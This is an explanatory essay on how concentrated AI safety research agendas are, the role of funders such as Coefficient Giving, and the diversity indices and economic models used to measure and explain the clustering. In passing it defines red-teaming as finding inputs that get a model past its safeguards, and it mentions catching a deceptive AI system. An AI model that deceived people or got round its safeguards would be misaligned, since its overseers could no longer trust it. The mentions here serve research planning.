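# Concentration of AI Safety Research Agendas and the Role of Funders and Donors

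## What is meant by concentration, and who pays for AI safety research

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. It is done in AI companies, universities, government institutes and independent nonprofit organisations, many of which depend on grants. Many organisations in the field work on similar questions, and a small number of funders have supplied much of its philanthropic money. The funding may explain the similarity, but researchers also end up on the same question when the evidence points there. A field in which everyone worked on something different would also have problems, including that nobody would check anyone else's results.

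### What the research covers

Definitions of AI safety research differ. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (Arb Research, 2025), an annual map of the field, covers technical work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects, and excludes policy, strategy and deliberate misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also excludes policy but includes misuse. AI ethics is a related field that studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the safety and ethics literatures and finds that catastrophic risk, and most work on the inner mechanisms of models, appear only in the safety literature.

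Whether AI safety research appears concentrated depends partly on which papers count as safety research. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, sorted conference papers using a broad definition of safety that includes robustness, a system's ability to keep working on unfamiliar or hostile input. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a narrow definition that covers highly capable systems and dangers such as loss of control or help with weapons. Of the 1,882 papers in both collections that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, 27% met the narrow definition. Both definitions include work on aligning, understanding and controlling highly capable, general-purpose AI, and most of the argument about funders concerns that work.

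A research agenda is a set of related questions and methods that a group pursues over several projects. In interpretability, researchers look inside a model to find out which internal parts and representations produce its answers. Alignment training means adjusting a model, with examples, human ratings or written principles, until it behaves as its developers intend. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways that people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise a system whose work they could not check unaided; *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* gives debate between AI systems as one example. Evaluations test what a model can do and what it tends to do, including unwanted behaviour such as carrying out a cyberattack. In red-teaming, researchers look for inputs that get a model past its safeguards, so that its defences can be improved. Multi-agent safety is the study of failures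 that appear when several AI systems interact, such as collusion. Theorists use mathematics and philosophy to work out what an agent or a goal is, and what can be proved about systems that do not exist yet.

These categories are rough. *Methodology*, the page that explains how Arb built its map, defines an agenda as work linked by similar methods, similar aims, "or something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Arb identified about 70 agendas. Some have a clear owner, like the work on circuits (small mechanisms inside a model) at the AI company Anthropic. Others, such as "iterative alignment", the everyday tuning of model outputs, are enormous but have no leader. Silva and Oduro divide the field into 19 subdomains. Broader categories produce fewer and larger agendas from the same papers.

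### Who pays, and how they decide

AI companies pay for a great deal of safety work, and their researchers don't have to apply for grants. Managers assign staff and computing power, and safety teams compete with product teams for both, with a large exception for safety work that is also product work. Companies have their own reasons to fund alignment training, because a chatbot that ignores instructions or insults its users does not sell. Arb Research estimates that iterative alignment has the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff, "in some sense", and says that most of the industry funds it.

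Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Its staff find most grantees through their own research, though they also publish calls for proposals on chosen topics. The judgement of a fairly small staff therefore affects many organisations, which is efficient if that judgement is good.

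In a pooled fund, several donors put money into one pot and a small team decides where it goes. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, is an example. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn supplies most of the money, and several recommenders judge the applications before the fund combines their views. Funder concentration therefore depends on both how few sources the money comes from and how few people decide where it goes. Counting funds overstates the number of sources because funds share donors. For example, the first backers of Lightcone Commons, a fund that started in 2026, include Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund.

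Governments mostly fund research by publishing a call for proposals, setting criteria in advance and asking experts to score the applications. Some also employ researchers directly, as the United Kingdom does in its AI Security Institute. Unlike private donors, officials have to justify their choices to people outside the field.

The remaining funders are individual donors, who range from an engineer with a few thousand dollars to spare to the newly very rich. Some hire advisers such as Longview Philanthropy, and others copy a funder they trust. They are short of donor attention, the time and notice that donors can give to finding and judging projects. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry in its map, which for 70 agendas comes to 140 hours, or nearly a month of full-time work, not counting the time spent collecting links. Arb itself calls the result shallow. The map also contained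 mistakes. A commenter who spoke for AE Studio, one of the organisations on the map, complained that the titles given for three of its outputs matched no real paper or post. Donors who read the map instead of the papers will be misled by any mistakes in it. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, paid for the map. That isn't evidence of bias, but it suggests that little of this kind of review happens without Coefficient Giving's money.

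### Four things that go under one name

Silva and Oduro cite Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who describe the AI safety community as people with shared commitments, shared methods and overlapping funding networks. That description may be fair, but it is confused as an explanation because each of these features can exist without the others. Complaints about concentration usually mix up four different things: few funders, few agendas, similar projects and shared beliefs.

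A field of ten laboratories could be concentrated in several ways. One donor might fund all ten but, not knowing what will work, choose ten people who disagree with each other and give each a different agenda. The field would then have a single funder but varied research. Alternatively, ten donors might each fund one laboratory, with all ten working on interpretability. The field would then have a single agenda, but one laboratory might be building a lie detector while another traces how a model does arithmetic, and their directors might disagree about the purpose of the work. Even with ten donors and ten agendas, the laboratories could duplicate work. If each needs a collection of conversations in which a model lies and none asks the others, the field pays for ten nearly identical collections. Finally, the projects might all look different while every director assumes that the first dangerous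 system will be a larger version of today's chatbots. If that assumption is wrong, having ten donors and ten agendas would offer very little protection.

The remedies differ as well. A shared folder would help the laboratories that built the same collection ten times, but a new donor would not. Adding more agendas does little when every director makes the same mistake about the future.

Clustering is an uneven spread of people, papers or money across research agendas, whatever its cause and whether it is good or bad. Convergence is a process in which organisations or funders that could have chosen differently come to choose similar questions. Clustering can happen without convergence. If companies hire hundreds more people to tune their chatbots, alignment training takes up a larger share of the field, even though nobody working on something else has switched. A snapshot of the field is therefore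 enough to show clustering, but showing convergence requires finding the people who had a choice and learning what influenced them.

### When is a second project a waste?

Even two projects on the same question can both be worthwhile. Duplication adds little because earlier work already answered the same question in the same way. Replication deliberately repeats earlier work to test whether a result holds. Projects can also overlap usefully when they cover much of the same ground but address different questions about it or use different tools.

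The two studies that disagreed about the edge of the field show how overlapping research can be useful. Both teams used a language model to sort thousands of conference papers into safety and ethics, and 4,317 papers appeared in both collections. Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers with whom, while Silva and Oduro studied which harms the papers discuss and what evidence they use. A funder considering both proposals might still have rejected the later one as a duplicate. When Silva and Oduro compared the two sets of labels, they matched well on ethics (81% of the papers labeled ethics in the earlier study kept that label) and badly on safety. Much of the value came from the overlap, since neither study alone could have shown where the labels agreed and where they differed.

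Silva and Oduro also show what replication looks like on a small scale. They ran their sorting again on samples of the papers, with the same instructions but a language model from a different developer. The two models agreed on 98% of papers about whether to keep them as safety or ethics at all. On whether that concern was more than a side note in the paper they agreed 85% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds, since most papers passed that test and two careless judges would often agree by luck. So the repeat earned its cost: it showed which of the study's numbers deserve less trust. (An outside team would have been a harder test, because the authors wrote the instructions that both models followed.)

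It would be duplication if a third team ran the same instructions through the same model on the same papers only because it had never heard of the other two. A list of grants or paper titles can't be used to tell this apart from replication, because it doesn't record whether anyone doubted the earlier answer or whether the later team knew about the earlier work.

### Five possible causes of convergence

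Five main factors could lead organisations to pick similar questions even when they could have chosen differently: shared evidence about what works, shared money, shared training and social ties, a preference for work that is easy to measure or publish, and access to models and computing power. These can all operate at once, but they should have different observable effects.

The innocent explanation for concentration is that researchers are responding to the same evidence. If an approach produces results, people should move to it, whoever pays them. Casper and Mindermann report a high level of agreement on research priorities among contributors who include staff of Alibaba, OpenAI and Tsinghua University. No single philanthropy funds the whole group, so shared funding is a poor explanation for everything its members agree on. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks that they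 are responding to the same findings. The organisers drafted a text, collected objections over several rounds and revised it to capture points of broad consensus, which filtered out disagreement. People can also agree because they share an assumption that has little evidence behind it. And the contributors hope that their consensus will inform research funding, in which case their agreement will lead to shared funding later.

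If funding causes research agendas to concentrate, groups with the same funder should resemble each other more than groups with different funders, and they should change direction when the funder does. But funders also choose whom to fund. A donor who likes interpretability and seeks out researchers already working on it will have a portfolio full of them without having influenced what they study.

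Training and social ties would spread an agenda from person to person. A newcomer learns the field from a mentor, takes over the mentor's questions and later hires others who find those questions natural. The makers of Arb's map evidently think something like this happens, since they allow leaders and collaborators to define an agenda. *Methodology* adds that the agendas on the latest map are less "charisma-based" than before. If social ties make agendas similar, researchers who trained together should have similar agendas even when their funders differ.

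Some questions can also be studied by scoring a model automatically, which quickly gives researchers results for a paper or grant report. Silva and Oduro found automated metrics in 94% of safety papers, against 69% of ethics papers, while about 1% of safety papers involved a study of people. This is consistent with a preference for measurable questions but doesn't prove one, because automatic scoring is often the sensible way to study a model. The available maps share this bias. Arb Research admits that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", and Silva and Oduro read only papers that conferences had accepted. Both miss research that is hard to publish, so neither shows how much of it there is.

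Access is the least psychological of the five. A small group that can reach a company's newest model only through its public interface can question and attack it but cannot look inside. To do that, the group needs an open-weight model, which anybody can download. Casper and Mindermann estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. They also describe experiments on the data from which a model first learns as expensive and slow, which puts much of that work out of reach for a group on a small grant. They say secure arrangements could give outsiders deeper access, but companies have put in place far less than is feasible. Two groups with different donors, teachers and theories of the problem may therefore both end up red-teaming the same chatbot because it is the model they can access.

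## How clustering and overlap can be measured

To test any of these explanations, an analyst needs to measure how clustered the field is. The result depends heavily on what the analyst counts and how they divide the field into agendas.

### What to count

Take an invented field with four agendas and a budget of $10 million a year.

| Agenda | Dollars | Staff | Papers | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
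| Interpretability | $5m | 20 | 16 | 5 |
| Evaluations | $3m | 12 | 20 | 5 |
| Scalable oversight | $1m | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Theory | $1m | 12 | 1 | 6 |

Interpretability is the largest agenda by money and staff, evaluations by papers, and theory by projects. Theory accounts for 10% of the money, 24% of the staff, 2.5% of the papers and 30% of the projects. These shares can differ because theorists need little besides salaries, interpretability researchers also rent computing power, and evaluators can write a new paper about every new model.

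Dollars are the right unit for measuring a funder's influence, but grant totals leave out free computing power and the safety work that companies pay for internally. Staff counts better reflect how much thought a question receives, though they treat a newcomer and a research director as equal. Paper counts are the easiest to collect and probably the worst measure of effort. The project is the natural unit for measuring duplication, but projects have no standard size. A funder may record one grant for work that the laboratory counts as four projects.

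The units also appear in separate records that must be linked. The US National Science Foundation offers downloadable data on its awards and their amounts, but not on the resulting papers. *SciSciNet*, an open database for the study of science, links the two using paper titles extracted from the web pages of 489,446 awards going back to 1959, but most private donors don't have such pages.

### From shares to an index

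The rest of the example uses dollars, so the four shares are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares. With pᵢ for the share of agenda i:

HHI = Σ pᵢ² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.36

A value of 0.36 means there is a 36% chance that two dollars drawn at random from the field's budget, with the first put back before the second is drawn, went to the same agenda. Squaring the shares gives most of the weight to the large agendas, and interpretability alone contributes 0.25 of the 0.36.

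American competition authorities use the HHI to decide which company mergers to worry about. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* uses percentages instead of fractions, so the maximum score is 10,000, and treats a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The invented field would score 3,600. Applying this threshold to research agendas would be a mistake. Five equal firms score 2,000, so any map with five agendas or fewer would count as highly concentrated, however the money was divided. The authorities also set the threshold with harm to competition in mind, and there is no reason to think that research goes wrong at the same level.

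The effective number, which is 1 divided by the HHI, is easier to interpret. Here it is 2.8, so the money is as concentrated as it would be if 2.8 agendas shared it equally. The choice of unit matters a lot. The same field has an effective number of 3.5 by staff, 3.9 by projects and 2.4 by papers.

Shannon entropy comes from information theory and measures how hard it is to guess which agenda a randomly drawn dollar went to. With ln for the natural logarithm:

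H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 1.17

Entropy is hard to interpret because it does not rise in proportion to the number of agendas. Four equal agendas have an entropy of 1.39 and eight have 2.08, so doubling the number of agendas raises entropy by only 50%. Raising e to the power of the entropy, H, solves this by converting it into another effective number, which is 3.2 for the invented field.

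So are there effectively 2.8 agendas or 3.2? Both answers are correct, because they give different weight to small agendas. Ecologists, who had the same problem with rare species, use a family of effective numbers known as Hill numbers:

D(q) = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The parameter q sets how much the large categories dominate the result. At q = 0 the formula counts the agendas, which gives 4. As q approaches 1 it gives the entropy version, 3.2, and at q = 2 it gives 1/HHI, or 2.8. As q grows without limit, only the largest share matters, which gives 1/0.5 = 2. An analyst can therefore make the same grants look more varied (4) or more concentrated (2) by choosing q.

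One good reason to prefer q = 1 when studying funders is that, according to *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019), it is the only version that meets the usual requirements and also separates variety within groups from differences between them. Suppose two equally rich donors together spread their money evenly over four agendas. If each donor supports all four, the effective number is 4 within each portfolio and 1 between them, giving a total of 4 × 1 = 4. If each supports a different two, it is 2 within and 2 between, giving 2 × 2 = 4. The total is the same, but one donor leaving would halve every agenda's budget in the first case and end all funding for two agendas in the second.

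### Counting how unlike the agendas are

All of these indices treat any two agendas as completely different. Stirling (2007) objects to this in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, arguing that diversity has three properties: variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly things are spread over them) and disparity (how different the categories are from each other). His example is that twenty varieties of beetle are less diverse than a somewhat smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals, whereas the HHI would rate the beetles as more diverse.

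Stirling's index, which most people now call Rao-Stirling diversity, multiplies the shares of each pair of categories by the distance between them and adds up the results:

D = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ, counting each pair once

Somebody has to supply the distances. Suppose that a panel rates them from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). It puts interpretability 0.4 from evaluations and 0.5 from scalable oversight, and puts evaluations 0.3 from scalable oversight. Theory is the outlier, at 0.9 from both interpretability and evaluations and 0.8 from scalable oversight. Then:

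D = (0.15 × 0.4) + (0.05 × 0.5) + (0.05 × 0.9) + (0.03 × 0.3) + (0.03 × 0.9) + (0.01 × 0.8) = 0.174

If every distance were 1, the same shares would give 0.32. Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann (2018), in *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals*, count each pair in both orders, which doubles the result from 0.174 to 0.348. That version is the average distance between two dollars drawn at random. Rao-Stirling values from two studies can be compared directly only if both used the same version.

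Stirling acknowledges that the distances are judgements and recommends repeating the calculation with the distances that different people would give. In AI safety, the choice of distances could matter more than any other. The panel above rated differences in method, but a critic might argue that interpretability, evaluations and scalable oversight all assume that dangerous systems will resemble today's chatbots, and rate those three only 0.1 apart. The index would then fall from 0.174 to 0.103.

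### Splitting and merging agendas

Suppose an analyst redraws the boundaries between agendas in the invented field, while everyone's job and every grant's size stay the same. *Guideline 1* gives the rule that merging two shares a and b raises the HHI by 2ab. The table applies this rule to two mergers and, in reverse, to a split of interpretability into equal halves, which the panel rates 0.2 apart. A merged agenda's distances are the dollar-weighted averages of its parts' distances.

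| Map | HHI | 1/HHI | Entropy | e^H | Rao-Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four agendas | 0.36 | 2.8 | 1.17 | 3.2 | 0.174 |
| Scalable oversight and theory merged | 0.38 | 2.6 | 1.03 | 2.8 | 0.166 |
| Interpretability and evaluations merged | 0.66 | 1.5 | 0.64 | 1.9 | 0.114 |
| Interpretability split in half | 0.235 | 4.3 | 1.51 | 4.5 | 0.187 |

The effective number based on the HHI ranges from 1.5 to 4.3 even though the field itself has not changed. This violates an axiom from ecology, stated in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), that merging two identical species should leave diversity unchanged. The HHI and entropy satisfy the axiom only if the categories are completely different, which research agendas never are. Rao-Stirling diversity does better because the split raises it by 7%, and would not have changed it if the panel had rated the two halves identical.

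The problem is just as large in real data. Khanbayov and Kurban sorted 80,814 papers from five AI conferences by keyword in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). Of the 19,800 papers from 2025, 3,720 (19%) had a keyword containing the phrase "language model", while about 1,296 (7%) had the specific label "large language models". Neither figure is wrong, but a claim that language models had taken over AI research would be much less convincing with the second.

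When software groups research into categories, the result depends on the software's settings. Belfiore, Salatino and Osborne (2022), in *Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI*, grouped the topics of 257,000 papers by how often they appeared together. Their algorithm returned between six and nine themes in every period from 1990 to 2022. Data mining, a leading theme in 2010–14, disappeared from the later results, which they attribute to the algorithm's sensitivity rather than to a collapse in data mining research. The steady number of themes therefore isn't evidence that the variety of AI research stayed constant.

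Rao-Stirling diversity doesn't always rise when the balance between agendas becomes more even, although Stirling intended that it should. Leydesdorff and colleagues cite a proof of this by Ronald Rousseau. In the invented field, equal shares for all four agendas give 0.2375, but a split of 30% for interpretability, 20% for evaluations, 10% for scalable oversight and 40% for theory gives 0.257, because theory is so unlike the other agendas. A donor who tried to maximise the index would therefore favour the agendas that differ most from the rest.

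Leydesdorff and colleagues propose an alternative index that measures the three properties separately and multiplies them: the fraction of available categories in use, 1 minus the Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality), and the average distance between categories. For the invented field, this gives 1 × 0.65 × 0.633 = 0.41. But the index fails the merging axiom, because splitting interpretability into two identical halves raises it to 0.44.

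Their evidence for the new index is also a little worrying. In an earlier comparison of patents from twenty cities, Rao-Stirling diversity put Rotterdam and Jerusalem above Shanghai and Paris, a result they call unsatisfying. The new index put Shanghai first and Rotterdam sixteenth. That may well be an improvement, but people who choose an index because its ranking matches what they already believed can't then use the ranking as evidence. An analyst of AI safety should choose the categories, distances and index before looking at the results, or report several indices together, as *Do synthesis centers synthesize?* did with seven measures of topic variety in research papers.

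### Finding similar projects from their text

Indices work on categories, so they can't detect when two teams are doing the same project within one agenda. To find this kind of overlap, analysts compare project descriptions, usually abstracts or grant summaries.

A computer turns each abstract into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the simplest version, each number is a count of how often one word appears. In newer versions a language model produces the numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors even if their wording differs. The analyst then calculates the cosine similarity of every pair, by multiplying the matching entries, adding up the products and dividing by the lengths of the two vectors:

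similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose we count only the words "probe", "lie" and "debate". One abstract uses them 2, 1 and 0 times, another 1, 2 and 0 times, and a third 0, 1 and 2 times. Each vector of counts has length √5. The first two abstracts have a similarity of (2 + 2 + 0)/5 = 0.8, while the first and third have a similarity of (0 + 1 + 0)/5 = 0.2.

Next, the analyst sets a similarity threshold, and people read the pairs that score above it. If the threshold is low, there are too many pairs to read, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of documents, and a thousand abstracts make 499,500 pairs. A high threshold leaves mostly copied text and misses teams that described the same idea in different words.

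Abstracts can also mislead. *Systematic Characterizations of Text Similarity in Full Text Biomedical Publications* found that similar abstracts are a good sign of similar papers, but it also listed papers whose full texts matched closely and whose abstracts did not. It recommends that people check the matches, since some are legitimate updates. A review called *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* describes how Ronald Kostoff searched papers on fractals with three matching techniques and then read the full texts of the candidates. He judged only a small fraction redundant and called that a lower limit, because the search missed rewritten text. He far more often found one study's worth of work split into several papers that differed only in some parameter. Such papers would inflate an agenda's share in any count of papers, even though they are not strictly duplicates.

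### The search for duplicate grants

In a January 2013 comment in *Nature*, Harold Garner, Lauren McIver and Michael Waitzkin used text matching on American research grants to look for scientists who had accepted money twice for the same project. Scientists may submit a proposal to several agencies, but may accept money for it from only one.

According to Virginia Tech's *Double-dipping scientists may have received millions in duplicate funding* (2013), the team compared 858,717 summaries of grants and contracts from the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation, the Departments of Defense and Energy, and the breast cancer charity Susan G. Komen. These form about 369 billion possible pairs, so even a false alarm rate of one in a million would leave about 369,000 pairs to read. Other accounts describe a smaller collection, such as the more than 630,000 summaries, going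 back to 1985, reported in HealthDay's *More Oversight Urged for Money Spent on Research* (2013).

The Transmitter's *Money matters* describes the next step most fully. The team read the summaries of the 1,300 most similar pairs of grants and compared their aims, leaving out large projects shared between agencies and grants for shared equipment. They judged that 167 pairs overlapped significantly. Those grants were worth about $200 million, of which an estimated $69 million may have paid for the same work twice. For 2007 to 2011, they found 39 pairs, involving more than $20 million.

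About 13% of the pairs that the software ranked highest survived a human reading. An analyst who skipped the reading and reported the software's matches as duplicates would have been wrong about most of them. The total is also small: $69 million out of roughly $200 billion in grants is about 0.03%. Garner suggested that the true figure could be as high as 2.5% of research funding, or $5.1 billion since 1985. That estimate is more than 70 times what his team found, and it rests on the assumption that the software misses duplicate grants as often as it misses plagiarised papers. (Garner had also founded a company that sells a commercial version of the software.)

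Even the 167 pairs were only suspected duplicates, because the team did not have the full grant files. Two agencies may pay for different parts of a project that neither would fund alone, and an agency that noticed the overlap may already have reduced its grant. Such cases are hard to identify from public summaries. Edge for Scholars' *Psst….Pass Me Those Aims?* explains that the agencies want these summaries written for the public, with anything confidential removed. Cossins reported in *One Project, Two Grants?* that journalists at *Nature* learned more by requesting the files on 22 of the pairs under the Freedom of Information Act. Private donors are not required to release their files under that act.

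An AI safety funder would need few resources to copy the method, since the field's grants number in the thousands at most, but would have to use it to answer a different question. A text search would flag two donors who knowingly share the cost of one laboratory, because their grant descriptions will be almost identical, even though nothing is wrong. It might well miss two laboratories that have never heard of each other but are building the same test and describing it in different words. To estimate how much the software misses, it would help to have people also read a random sample of low-scoring pairs without seeing the scores.

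### Four tests of whether clustering does harm

None of these measures can show that clustering is bad. Stirling notes that deliberate diversification means supporting options that would otherwise look worse, and that it can sacrifice economies of scale. He treats the value of a portfolio as the performance of its parts plus the value of its diversity, with a weight on diversity that somebody has to choose. If the weight is zero, the best option should get all the resources. These measures cover only the diversity part. To say that a field is too clustered, one needs evidence about the harm that clustering does, and four tests could provide some.

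An agenda is crowded if the next dollar would do less good there than in a neglected agenda. Average results per dollar are a misleading measure of this. Suppose the $5 million for interpretability produced 50 useful results and the $1 million for theory produced five. Interpretability produced twice as many results per dollar on average. But if the last million spent on interpretability produced only two of the 50, and another million for theory would produce four, then interpretability is crowded.

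The test needs data on what each agenda gained as its budget grew, or at least a list of the proposals each would fund next. Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV* describes a similar calculation in biomedicine, where Wahls (2018) concluded that about $400,000 per lead investigator would produce the most citations per dollar. Citations would be a bad measure for comparing safety agendas, because a crowded agenda has more people to cite each paper. It would be better to have the work rated by judges who don't know which agenda got the extra money. The fair comparison is to look at an agenda before and after it grew, alongside agendas that did not grow in the same years. Better still, a funder could randomly choose which proposals to fund among those that had just missed the cut.

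One way to measure overlap is to ask whether projects would fail for the same reason. Suppose a field has ten projects, each with a 20% chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Suppose instead that all ten depend on one assumption about future AI systems, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each project independently has a 40% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each project still has a 20% chance overall, so a funder judging them one at a time would notice no difference. But the chance of at least one success falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰), or just under 50%. Adding a hundred more projects that depend on the same assumption could not raise it above 50%.

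In finance, analysts estimate this type of dependence from past movements in share prices. Research projects have no prices, so an analyst would have to ask each team, before it starts, which assumptions would make the project fail if they were false. Forecasters could then estimate how likely each project is to succeed if a given assumption is true and if it is false. The analyst should apply the same method to pairs of projects drawn at random from different agendas and compare them with pairs within an agenda. If the random pairs share nearly as many assumptions, spreading money over more agendas would give little protection.

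**Did similar projects know of each other?** The answer helps distinguish accidental duplication from replication. Finding it requires each team's start date and some record of what the team knew by then, such as the related work in its grant application, its messages or an interview. The publication date can't replace the start date, because a team may discover similar work midway and cite it at the end. A missing citation doesn't prove that the team was unaware of the work. The comparison should be between equally similar pairs of projects, either with and without a common funder or from this year and a few years earlier. If a shared funder introduces its grantees to each other, pairs with a common funder should know of each other more often, and funder concentration would then be preventing some duplication.

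**Were good proposals outside the cluster refused?** If a donor receives 90 proposals on interpretability and 10 on everything else, a portfolio with 90% interpretability is no sign of bias. Testing for bias requires records of refused proposals as well as funded ones, with the agenda and reviewers' scores for each. Comparing how the funded and refused projects did later isn't enough, because the money itself helps. The study of American medical grants in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* left out unfunded proposals for this reason and compared 137,215 funded grants with each other. A fairer test compares funding decisions for proposals inside and outside the cluster that got similar scores. Since the scores may share the funder's bias, a second panel with different views should rescore a sample without knowing the original decisions.

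This test works badly for the most important funders. A funder whose staff find most grantees themselves, like Coefficient Giving, has no large set of rejected applications to examine. Researchers also learn what a donor likes and don't propose anything else. Ideas dropped before the proposal stage usually leave no record, so an analyst would have to ask researchers about them.

### Fair comparisons for the field as a whole

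An even spread is the wrong baseline, since nobody thinks every agenda deserves the same amount, and small fields can look clustered by chance. If ten equally sized projects each picked one of four agendas at random, the average HHI would be 0.25 + 0.75/10 = 0.325, almost as high as the invented field's 0.36. With a thousand projects, it would be 0.251. An analyst should therefore simulate random assignment with the real number of projects before interpreting a high score.

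An earlier year of the same field is a natural comparison, provided the analyst uses the same categories for both years. If the later map has 70 agendas and the earlier one had 30, the effective number may rise just because the later mapmakers were more thorough. Growth in the field also changes the baseline, as the simulation shows, so if the HHI falls while the number of projects triples, the fall may be due only to that growth.

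Comparing AI safety with the rest of AI research helps separate the effects of safety funders from trends found in any fast-moving science. Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 papers a year with a language-model keyword through 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, an increase that safety donors did not cause. If safety researchers shifted to language models at about the same speed, their donors are a weak explanation for the shift. But because safety researchers work on the same models as everyone else, this comparison can't show the effects of access to those models. For that, an analyst would need a young field that has concentrated donors but doesn't work on language models.

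## Formal models of how researchers choose among questions

An analyst who calls a field crowded needs some idea of how a better-organised field would look. Philosophers of science and economists have tried to work this out with models. They calculate the best way to distribute researchers across the available approaches, then compare it with the distribution that would result if each researcher chose alone. The difference depends mostly on what the researchers want and what they know about each other.

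### Five teams and two approaches

Suppose a field has five teams and two approaches to a single problem. Approach A is viable, meaning that it can solve the problem, with probability 0.6, and approach B is viable with probability 0.3. They are never both viable, and with probability 0.1 neither is. Each team working on a viable approach has an independent 0.5 chance of success, so the probability that at least one of n teams succeeds is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. If an approach succeeds, all the teams working on it share the credit equally.

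With a teams on A and b teams on B, the field's chance of success is:

0.6 × (1 − 0.5^a) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.5^b)

A team's expected credit is its own approach's part of that sum, divided by the number of teams on the approach.

| Teams on A | Teams on B | Field succeeds | Credit per team on A | Credit per team on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 58.1% | 11.6% | – |
| 4 | 1 | 71.25% | 14.1% | 15% |
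| 3 | 2 | 75% | 17.5% | 11.25% |
| 2 | 3 | 71.25% | 22.5% | 8.75% |

The best split is three teams on A and two on B, but it isn't stable. Each team on B can expect 0.225/2 = 11.25% of the credit. If one moves to A, it becomes one of four teams there and can expect 0.5625/4 = 14.1%, so it moves. After that, no team gains by switching. A team leaving A would drop from 14.1% to 11.25%, and the last team on B would drop from 15% to 11.6%. The field settles at four teams on A and one on B, with a 71.25% chance of success.

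A team's move from B to A raises the chance of success through A by 3.75 points and lowers the chance through B by 7.5 points. The team still gains because it takes credit from the three teams already on A, whose expected credit falls from 17.5% to 14.1% each. This transfer of credit does not benefit the field as a whole.

If the teams ignored each other and picked the likelier approach, all five would work on A and the field would succeed 58.1% of the time. Competition for credit closes more than three quarters of the gap between that and the best possible result. Teams that cared only about the field's success and could see where everyone else was working would do better still, because they would stay split three and two. If these teams couldn't see each other, though, they might well all pick A.

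Disagreement can also help. Suppose two of the five teams wrongly think that B is more likely to succeed. They stay on B while the other three stay on A, and the field gets the 75% that five well-informed teams could not achieve.

### Credit as a way of spreading researchers

The five teams are a small case of a model in Kitcher (1990), *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, in which chemists try to find the structure of an imaginary molecule. Everyone agrees that X-ray crystallography is more likely to succeed than guesswork with toy models. In one country, every chemist therefore uses crystallography, and they never find the structure. In a neighbouring country, the chemists are egoists who want a prize. Some of them try guesswork because fewer rivals are doing it, which gives their country a better chance of finding the structure.

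Kitcher gives each method a ceiling, p, which is its chance of success with unlimited staff, and a number k for how quickly it responds to extra people. If n people succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), then out of N people the best number to put on the better method is:

n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/2k

For the five teams, k is ln 2, so the formula gives 2.5 + 0.5 = 3. When the methods respond quickly, prize-seekers instead split roughly in proportion to the ceilings, with p₁N/(p₁ + p₂) people on the better method. For A and B, this puts about two thirds of them on A, regardless of the size of the field.

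Two thirds of the teams is too many for A, but this hardly matters in a large field. With fifty teams, the best split puts 25 or 26 on A, while 34 choose it if they follow their own interests. This lowers the field's chance of success by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, because the 16 teams left on B are plenty to find out whether it works. Such crowding is harmful when there are few teams or when each makes slow progress.

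Some methods yield almost nothing until enough people use them, and here Kitcher is less cheerful about self-interest. One deserter can't make such a method productive, so nobody goes first, and a large community may stay stuck on the favourite. His remedy is a little autocracy: the head of a laboratory can move a whole group at once. (A funder could get the same effect by paying several teams to start together.)

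Kitcher's argument assumes that his chemists know each method's odds of success, know how many people use each method, can switch freely and are equally talented, and that anyone can recognise a correct answer. He defends the exact odds as an idealised version of researchers' rough sense that a method has too many or too few people working on it. That seems fair, but the assumption that everyone can recognise success is harder to defend.

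In real science, the first person to make a discovery gets most of the credit. This alone changes nothing in the example, since a one-in-four chance of all the credit is worth the same on average as a quarter share. Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), treats the custom of rewarding only the first discoverer as a way to allocate researchers among programmes. He argues that it works especially well where a second success would add little. For example, there is little benefit in discovering the structure of the same molecule twice.

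A second way to catch a deceptive AI system, on the other hand, might be very useful, because the first might fail. The harm from crowding depends on how useful a second success is. In a version of the example where A and B are viable independently of each other, both can work. If one success is enough, a three-two split gives a 63.2% chance of success and a four-one split gives 62.8%, so crowding does almost no harm. If safety requires both approaches to succeed, the chances are 11.8% and 8.4%, so crowding lowers the chance of success by more than a quarter.

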